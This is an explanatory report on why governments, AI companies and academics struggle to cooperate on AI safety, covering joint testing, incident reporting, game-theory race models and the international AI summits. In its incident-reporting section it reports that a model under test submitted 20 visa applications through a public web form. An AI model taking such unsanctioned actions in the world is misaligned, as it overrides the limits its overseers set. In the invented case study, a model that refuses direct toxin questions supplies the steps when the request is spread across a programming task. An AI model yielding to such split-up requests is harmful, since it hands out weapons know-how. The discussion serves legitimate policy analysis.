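# Obstacles to joint work on AI safety between governments, companies and academics

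## Who works together on AI safety, and what joint work requires

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. It includes research on how AI models behave, tests of what they can do, safeguards against misuse, and rules for the companies that develop them. Few organisations can do all of this alone. Companies control access to the strongest models. Governments make binding law and hold the secret knowledge of weapons that testers need to judge whether a model's advice about weapons would work. Universities and independent testers bring expertise and have no model to sell. All of these groups have called for joint work since Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023.

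Joint work on AI safety has lagged behind the calls for it. An international network of government institutes published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. The United States took no part in the third, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of each institute's roles, found no later one. Commercial and national rivalry, secrecy, conflicting laws and differing aims all hinder joint work, but they hinder some kinds more than others, since a treaty and a literature review, for example, require very different things from the people involved.

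### The parties

Governments do most of their technical work through AI safety or security institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which had "AI Safety Institutes" in its name until December 2025. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. China is not a member.

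The companies that matter most here build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold of computing power, so a model can fall behind it within months and the group's membership shifts. Several of the American companies also work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that funds research and runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement.

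Academics study models and invent many of the methods that others use. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test models or check developers' claims. Among international bodies, the United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominates experts to international reviews. Civil society groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI do research, press governments to act, and bring together people who would not otherwise meet.

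### Coordination and collaboration

Officials use "cooperation" for almost any friendly contact. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses it to cover both coordination and collaboration. In *coordination*, parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, which they then pursue separately and in parallel. In *collaboration*, they pursue shared goals jointly. The paper acknowledges that scholars do not agree on these terms, but the distinction is useful because coordination requires much less of the parties than collaboration does.

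Bucknall and colleagues' example of coordination is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In it, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union reaffirmed their "shared intent" to guide AI towards good uses, but the statement didn't require them to work together. As an example of collaboration, Bucknall and colleagues cite joint testing by the American and British AI safety institutes. In 2024, for example, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and gave Anthropic their findings.

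Real cases do not fit the definitions neatly. The ministers in Seoul also planned to share test datasets "as appropriate" and to write testing guidelines together, which would count as collaboration if they did it. The joint test included much parallel work. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests". To test hacking skills, the American institute used 40 public challenges and the British institute used 47, including 32 it had developed privately, so an outside reader cannot compare the two scores. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

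### From statements to binding limits

Depending on the kind of joint work, a party may have to share information, let others use a model, provide staff, give legal permission, or accept limits on its own freedom of action. The table lists the kinds from least to most demanding.

| Kind of joint work | What a party hands over |
|---|---|
| Common statement | Very little; some freedom to change its position without embarrassment |
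| Shared research | Staff time and knowledge, most of it publishable |
| Common test methods | Test designs and data; freedom to measure in its own way |
| Joint tests | Staff, working test material, and results before publication |
| Access to unreleased models | Use of the model, and often a government's consent |
| Incident reports | Prompt and unflattering information about its own failures |
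| Binding limits | Freedom of action, and entry for whoever checks compliance |

**Common statements** are easy to sign because signatories keep nearly every option they had. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. A statement can still help an official hold a ministry or a company to its word.

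**Shared research** takes more effort, and the most successful examples have avoided secret material. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises existing science with guidance from more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations. The list of countries and organisations that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States, although American companies reviewed drafts and American academics helped to write the text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a research agenda with contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It argues that much safety research is an "area of mutual interest", as aircraft safety is for Boeing and Airbus, at least where it does not touch sensitive intellectual property. Carrying out an agenda together is harder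 than agreeing on one, because new experiments can improve a model's general abilities as a side effect (a capability externality), and competitors may not want to share those improvements.

Joint work also requires **common test methods**. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. If two institutes evaluate the same model in different ways, neither can rely on the other's result. Members of the International Network have agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for, report their methods so that others can repeat them, and estimate their uncertainty. They have not settled how much detail to share, because a full account of how to draw out a dangerous ability can help others do the same. Governments can also withhold their test methods, which makes it very hard for foreign institutes to align their own tests. The White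 House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not released it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*.

**Joint tests** require people to work side by side, or at least on the same model, but they can start small. For their first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes chose Llama 3.1 405B, and their experts met weekly to plan tests and compare results, according to NIST. Meta had already published the model's weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone who has them to run and alter the model, so the institutes needed no special permission. They used established public tests because they wanted to learn how to work together and did not expect new findings.

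Joint work becomes much riskier when it involves chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or the knowledge needed to make them. Much of that knowledge is dual-use, so the same laboratory method can serve a vaccine or a weapon. A demanding test of whether a model can help make a pathogen has an answer key that is itself dangerous. Exchanging staff also carries a risk, because testers take home whatever the host has let them learn. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes a 2024 agreement in which the American and British institutes said they would explore such exchanges.

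**Access to unreleased models** requires a company to share its main asset, at least in part. Most outsiders have only API access, which lets them send inputs to a model over the internet and receive outputs. The company keeps the weights, can log every query, and can close the account. Even this carries a commercial risk, because a customer who collects enough outputs can train a second model on them to copy the first one's abilities (distillation). Government testers want more access than ordinary customers get. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. The companies may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can then see what the model itself can do, but the company is sharing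 a more dangerous product than the public will receive.

**Incident reporting** requires companies to share less material than testing does but to be more candid, because they can't choose when something goes wrong as they can choose when to offer a model for testing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers and governments share near misses, attack patterns and defensive lessons as well as actual incidents, perhaps through a dedicated centre like those in other high-risk industries. In October 2026, shortly after Anthropic informed the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, the White House's AI task force told companies that they must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. The order named no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after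 Anthropic disclosure*. It also concerns reports to the US government. For reports to be useful across borders, countries would first need a common definition of an incident and rules on who must tell whom, as Bucknall and colleagues point out.

**Binding limits** require more of participants than other kinds of joint work. A state or company that accepts one gives up the right to do something it might later want to do, such as release a model that fails a certain test. It must usually accept verification too, and an inspector counting the chips in a data centre may also learn how its owner guards it. Binding law exists within single jurisdictions, such as California's SB 53, the subject of the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026). *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) calls worldwide agreement on uniform standards with binding enforcement unrealistic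 while states distrust one another. It recommends starting with domestic schemes, agreements between two countries, and pilots in single sectors.

The ranking is approximate. For instance, a joint test on a public model is less demanding than handing over a secret set of test questions. But the more demanding kinds of joint work depend on the less demanding ones. Two governments cannot enforce a limit on models with dangerous biological abilities until they agree on how to measure those abilities, and they will struggle to agree if their scientists never work together.

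### One finding, and the places where it could stop

An invented case shows how the obstacles connect. A team at an American university is studying an American company's newest model through its API. The model refuses direct questions about making a toxin, but it supplies the steps when the team spreads the request across a long programming task. Nobody on the team can tell whether the steps would work. Specialists at a government institute abroad can, and the team would like them to check.

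The finding might never leave the university. The team got its result by defeating safeguards, which a company's terms of use may forbid. Unless the company offers a safe harbour, a promise not to penalise researchers who act in good faith, a cautious university lawyer may tell the team to drop the project. The company might also mistake thousands of automated queries for distillation and close the account. The researchers also have a reason to publish instead of spending six months in confidential discussion with a company, because only the paper would help their careers.

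Outside testers who report a weakness cannot tell whether it lies in the model or in a filter around it. The company can find out by running the model without the filter and checking its training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out how much a company could tell outside testers about that data. At the lowest level, it would disclose which dual-use topics the data include, and at the next, what proportion of the data those topics make up. An ordinary API customer is not entitled to either. The company may well fix the fault without announcing it, since publicity would hurt its sales but not its competitors'. Those competitors may have the same fault, but before the company warns them, its lawyers will want to know what it can discuss under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Frontier Model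 Forum offers a channel for such warnings, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) found very little public detail on how it works.

If the company does tell Washington, the finding becomes CBRN information in government hands. Officials could classify it, restrict its export, or insist on finishing their own tests first. Something close to the last of these happened in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's institute until American officials had tested them, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from the British. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph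 report that The Straits Times carried in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The two countries are close allies with a record of testing models together. If the specialists had worked for a Chinese institute, the finding would probably never have reached American officials.

A foreign institute may be busy with risks that its own government ranks higher. It may also have no legal power to demand a model without its filters. Britain's institute, for example, has relied on companies to agree voluntarily to tests before release. Countries may also disagree about what counts as a failure. In its account of the Claude test, NIST noted that ideas of acceptable use differ between the United States and Britain.

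Removing one obstacle may change little, as a rough calculation shows. A university team's finding might have to pass six steps: the university lets the work continue, the team reports the finding, the company confirms it, the company tells its government, the government lets it go abroad, and the foreign institute manages to check it. If each step has an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, the finding gets through with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Making any one step certain raises that only to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Real steps are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance of success. A company that expects its government to hold back a report has less reason to file one, while a good safe harbour would encourage both the university and the team.

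The team could take a shortcut by writing directly to the foreign institute, without involving the company or the US government. The model is already on sale, so the institute could repeat the prompts through the API, and its specialists could judge whether the steps would work. But the institute could not examine the model without its filters or make the company fix it, and the researchers would be legally responsible for having sent possible weapons information abroad.

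## Why parties that all want safety may still not cooperate

The company, the university and the governments in that example could all want the weakness fixed and still fail to fix it together, because each has to act without knowing what the others will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, distinguishes two situations that look alike to an outsider. In the first, the parties would cooperate if they trusted each other. In the second, they would not cooperate even then, unless the rewards or penalties changed.

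### Two games

Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to be careful (test thoroughly and delay a release if something looks wrong) or fast. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Be fast | 4 or 2.5 | 1 |

Both developers would rather have 3 each than 1 each, so both can sincerely say they want everyone to be careful. Their choice depends on how much a fast developer gains when its rival is careful. Let *p* be the probability one developer assigns to its rival being careful. Its expected payoff from being careful is then 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*.

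If a developer gets 4 by going fast against a careful rival and 1 by going fast against a fast one, its expected payoff from speed is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival is careful. That is 1 more than the expected payoff from care, whatever *p* is. In this **prisoner's dilemma**, both developers go fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

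If speed has a payoff of 2.5 when the other developer is careful, and *p* is the probability that the other is careful, the expected payoff from speed is 2.5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 1.5*p*. Care is better when 3*p* > 1 + 1.5*p*, so when *p* > 2/3. This is a **stag hunt**, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both developers being careful and both being fast are stable outcomes, because in either case neither developer gains by changing course alone.

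Trust means a high *p*, and verification can raise it. Suppose an inspection raises a developer's confidence that its rival will take care from 60% to 90%. In the stag hunt, care goes from slightly worse than speed (an expected payoff of 1.8 against 1.9) to clearly better (2.7 against 2.35). In the prisoner's dilemma, the inspection doesn't change the developer's best choice, because a developer gains 1 by going fast even when it is certain that its rival will take care.

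Verification can help in a prisoner's dilemma only if the inspectors' findings have consequences. A fine of more than 1 for being fast would be enough, and repeating the game might be too. Suppose that each round has an even chance of leading to another, and that a developer stays careful until it catches its rival being fast, after which it is always fast too. Two developers who follow this rule expect 6 each over the whole game. A developer that is always fast expects only 5 against a rival that follows the rule, 4 in the first round and 1 later. Against an always-fast rival, however, a developer expects 1 if it follows the rule and 2 if it is always fast. The choice between the two strategies is therefore a stag hunt, in which a developer does better to follow the rule if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one half. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The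 Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also compare repeated prisoner's dilemmas to stag hunts, and warn that very rapid progress in AI could make the real contest more like a single round.

Researchers disagree about which game-theory model fits AI developers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favour racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all mental tasks, assume a prisoner's dilemma, and it disputes the payoffs they assign.

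Much of the disagreement concerns danger that falls on everyone. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma above, both developers suffer an expected loss of 1.5 if at least one of them is fast. Against a careful rival, a developer now gets 2.5 from being fast, which is less than the 3 it gets from being careful. Against a fast rival, it suffers the loss either way, so the loss cancels out of the comparison and being fast is still better, at −0.5 rather than −1.5. The shared danger has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with the same two-thirds threshold, but both developers may still end up being fast. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from this kind of cancellation that fear of being overtaken will win and an arms race will follow.

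Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They model two states that each choose between pausing work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and racing, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses even if the other races. If they think it would be less bad, they may face a stag hunt, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. If they think it would be less bad still, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Much therefore depends on how much danger a second racer adds to the first. In the worked example, a developer would do better to be careful, even against a fast rival, if a second fast developer added more than 1 to the shared loss.

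Danger that builds up slowly is also easy to overlook. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Once the chance of ruin passes about 13%, both would do better to be safe, even though being unsafe pays more in every round.

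### How a race affects safety

Real developers can give up a little safety or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

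Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its safety level alone. That level depends on what the teams know:

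- **Nothing, even about themselves:** every team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Giving up a sliver of safety, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, because the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway and would now win with a riskier AI. Gain and cost balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*).
- **Only their own capability:** a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble most.
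- **Everyone's capability:** the top team wins with *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for three sets of values:

| Setting | Teams know nothing | Teams know themselves | Teams know everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
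| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever even one rival is close behind. As skill matters more, a close rival becomes less likely, but the chance that every team is weak shrinks faster, so public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge. In the last row, where there is less enmity and skill matters less, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

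This result is awkward for anyone who wants developers to show each other what their AI systems can do, but it applies only to knowledge of capability. The model leaves out the possibility that one team could give the others a safeguard that didn't slow them down, which could make all of them safer. The race in the model also has a finishing line, while Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead.

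Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their two-state model, a state with a lead of *k* in score wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*mk*</sup>), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the model approaches the earlier one. With enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Public knowledge leads close rivals to take more risks but makes rivals who find that they are far apart more cautious, and this second effect is stronger when a small lead has less influence on who wins.

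Secrecy can also intensify a race. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its long-range missiles without proving that it had them. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use such cases to illustrate their model, not to test it. They acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and nobody can yet say which side of the line AI is on.

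Information about capabilities can also help rivals restrain themselves when they can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of that research. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies is for both firms to race. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader stops until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, as in a stag hunt. Hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Openness about capability is therefore most useful where rivals can detect a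 breach and respond to it, and most dangerous where each of them makes a single decisive gamble.

### Five conditions, and how much of them anyone can see

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, asked what would make companies more likely to develop AI responsibly if others did the same. In their general version of the two games, the outcome is worth *a* to a company if both it and its rival are careful, *b* if only the company is careful, *c* if only the rival is careful, and *d* if both put speed first. If the rival is careful with probability *p*, care is the better choice when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Each of their five conditions changes one of these variables.

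| Condition | Meaning | Change in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that others will be careful | *p* rises |
| Shared upside | More to gain if everyone is careful | *a* rises |
| Low exposure | Less to lose by being careful alone | *b* rises |
| Low advantage | Less to gain by exploiting a careful rival | *c* falls |
| Shared downside | More to lose if everyone is fast | *d* falls |

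In the stag hunt above, improving any one of the four payoffs by half a point lowers the confidence a developer needs that the other will cooperate from two thirds to one half. The same change achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, but law can make larger changes. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and customers make them pay for more of the harm they cause.

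Outsiders can see part of the advantage of moving fast. They can compare released models, look up the legal penalties, and see how much companies are prepared to spend. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, cites an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. But comparing released models can mislead, because a company's best internal model may be well ahead of its released one.

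Surveys give some idea of the shared downside. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. But those researchers don't decide when a company releases a model, and it is much harder to find out how heavily the people who do decide weigh such a risk.

Trust can only be observed indirectly. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. Rivals can read the promise but have to guess whether OpenAI would keep it. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of several American AI companies backed a slower pace of development in September 2026. Their support does not show which of the two games the companies are in, because in both games everyone would rather all be careful than all rush.

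A careful company's **shared upside** and **exposure** are the hardest factors to observe. To measure them, an outsider would have to know what a company that delayed a model would have earned without the delay, and what it would have earned if its rivals had delayed too.

### Is there a race at all?

Some critics say the US-China AI race is partly a story that American companies tell because it is useful to them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the story has been used in lobbying. In 2024, for example, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models before release, warned on a website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

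China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese state has also not made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which Transformer says a serious state-led AGI project would require. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025), Kulacki reports hearing a Chinese academic say at a meeting in Tokyo that there was some interest in AGI but that it was not driving Communist Party policy.

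Other analysts read the evidence differently. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the AI+ plan itself ties frontier models to industrial upgrading, with milestones up to 2035. *Wuhan’s AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, states that the United States and China are racing to build AGI and that China's government shares that goal. A later article in The Wire China says that the strong Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 shocked people who had mistaken Beijing's interest in applications for a lack of interest in the frontier. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI but only encourages people to "explore pathways" towards it, as translated in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

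These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a Chinese company can try to build the most advanced AI while its government cares more about factories. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers generally talk less about AGI as a turning point, with the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions. There is much less dispute that American companies are racing. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan rejects the word "race" for the two countries but says that American developers are trying to reach AGI before each other. The race models therefore fit American companies better than the two governments.

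Developers can also start a race because they wrongly expect one. If two developers in the stag hunt each wrongly put the chance of a careful rival at 50%, each expects a higher payoff from going fast (1.75 against 1.5). Both then go fast, which seems to confirm what each believed about the other. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai described something similar. The participant said the American plan opened by declaring a race for "global dominance", which made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Better information could break such a cycle in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would race even if they understood each other perfectly.

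### Many players, divided players, different aims

Roussel and colleagues defend their use of two players by arguing that very few countries have enough computing power and talent. The number of players matters more among companies. Suppose that a developer in the stag hunt has five rivals, and that a single fast one reduces the payoff from care to 0. To choose care, the developer must be more than two-thirds confident that all five will be careful. If their choices are independent, each must be more than 92% likely to be careful, since 0.92⁵ is about 0.66. Agreement among most of the leading companies may therefore do little to reassure any of them.

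The models also treat each country as one decision-maker, although the people and companies within it want different things. Anthropic, for example, has called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia has called such controls misguided. According to Chatham House, France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's rules for the large AI models on which others build, because they feared for their competitiveness. A government also may not know whether its own companies are careful. Regulators mostly lack the computing resources to check, Chatham House notes, and rely on what developers report or voluntarily let them see. The United States and China could therefore make a sincere promise in official talks that neither government was able to keep.

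Finally, both players in the simple games want the same prize. If American companies mainly want to reach AGI first and China's government mainly wants AI in its factories, one side's success harms the other less. This is lower enmity, which reduces the danger in the race models. Different attitudes to disaster increase it. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that fears disaster more will still lower its own safety when its rival fears disaster less. Many other countries have no frontier models, are not racing to build them, and depend on American or Chinese technology. Chatham House finds that middle powers have become less willing to regulate strictly because they worry about keeping their access to that technology.

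## How differing national priorities weaken common commitments

Governments that are not racing anyone may still want different things from AI. When they negotiate a joint text, drafters can cut whatever any government objects to, use wording vague enough for everyone to accept, or add subjects until the original one is only a small part of the document. Drafters have done all three at the AI summits, where governments have met since 2023 to set out shared aims.

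### Four summits

| Summit | Stated aim | Who signed the main text | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Understand and reduce the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | No government present refused |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and international bodies | United States, United Kingdom |
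| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spread the benefits of AI | About 90 countries and international bodies | No leading AI power refused |

Britain named the first meeting the AI Safety Summit and focused it on frontier models. In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories, including the United States and China, warned that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to identify shared risks and study them together, but each kept control of its own policy, accepting that approaches could differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

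South Korea, the next summit host, put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. The ministers in Seoul still made one fairly specific promise, which was to develop thresholds for when a frontier model's abilities would pose a severe risk unless its developer acted to reduce it, and to have proposals ready to discuss at the following summit, in France. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed separate safety commitments for companies.

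The Paris statement contained no thresholds. France, which chaired the summit with India, called it the AI Action Summit and wanted to discuss investment, jobs, energy and public access as well as risk. The signatories, who included China and India, praised the earlier summits' work on safety in a short passage, but devoted most of the text to narrowing digital divides, avoiding concentrated markets, protecting workers and making AI sustainable.

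The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit, for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Britain signed agreements on sustainability and cyber security at the same summit, so it was not objecting to joint statements in general. Vice President JD Vance came closest to explaining the American refusal in a speech at the summit, where he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Stronger language on national security might have satisfied Britain, but it would not have addressed the American dislike of regulation, and it might have put off countries that had come to discuss development.

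A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, as did China. Every G7 member signed it, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The declaration initially had 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers, and the count later reached 91. The two governments that had refused in Paris could probably sign this time because the text required so little of them. It contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), and it stressed respect for national sovereignty, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

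Signatories at Bletchley treated safety as a way to prevent catastrophe, while those in New Delhi treated it as a way to get people to use AI, calling secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". The hosts in Seoul and Paris had already moved much of the focus from hazards to benefits, although *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes New Delhi as a decisive shift. The rising number of signatures does not show growing agreement, because India invited far more governments than Britain did.

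### New names for the institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work would not change, but the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and gave it a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute continued to test whether models could help people with weapons or hacking. It also kept its access to unreleased American models, access that the White House tried to delay in September 2026. The renaming therefore mostly confirmed which subjects the institute would study, and its main work changed little.

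In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the institute's voluntary agreements with companies and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It must now also examine foreign AI systems for hidden risks and resist foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome to American companies. Resisting such rules makes it an awkward partner for the EU, which writes them.

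CAISI's published work reflects its new tasks. Its September 2025 report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek assessed their skills and resistance to misuse, and also found that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did.

Much of the AI safety agenda survived under other names. As Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* points out, the Trump administration's July 2025 action plan never used the phrase "AI safety", but it covered similar concerns under headings such as "interpretability, control, and robustness" and gave testing its own section. CAISI also widened its access to models through agreements with three more companies in May 2026, but its place in government is less secure. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release.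 According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and left NIST, CAISI's parent, with a consultative role.

The International Network replaced "safety" with "measurement" in its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the Network's coordinator. The new name cannot explain why the United States was absent from the third joint test, which came out five months earlier. The change may have helped keep the United States in the group, because a government can support measurement without accepting anyone else's view of which risks matter. But members who agree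 on a measurement still have to agree on what to do about a bad result.

### What each government wants

The Trump administration wants American companies to lead in AI and other countries to buy from them. At the New Delhi summit, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, presented a programme to export the American "AI stack", a package of chips, data centres, models and applications. Scott and Pan (2026) explain in *Allies and partners* that leading companies in partner countries can connect to the American stack, public lenders help with the cost, and a branch of the Peace Corps sends technical staff. The most advanced technology goes first to countries that align their export controls with Washington's. Scott and Pan also report that some partners fear the United States could switch off their systems in a dispute, and that these partners are pursuing "digital sovereignty", or control over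 the AI on which they depend. A government with that fear has reason to scrutinise any common safety standard that American officials propose, in case the standard also ties it to American suppliers.

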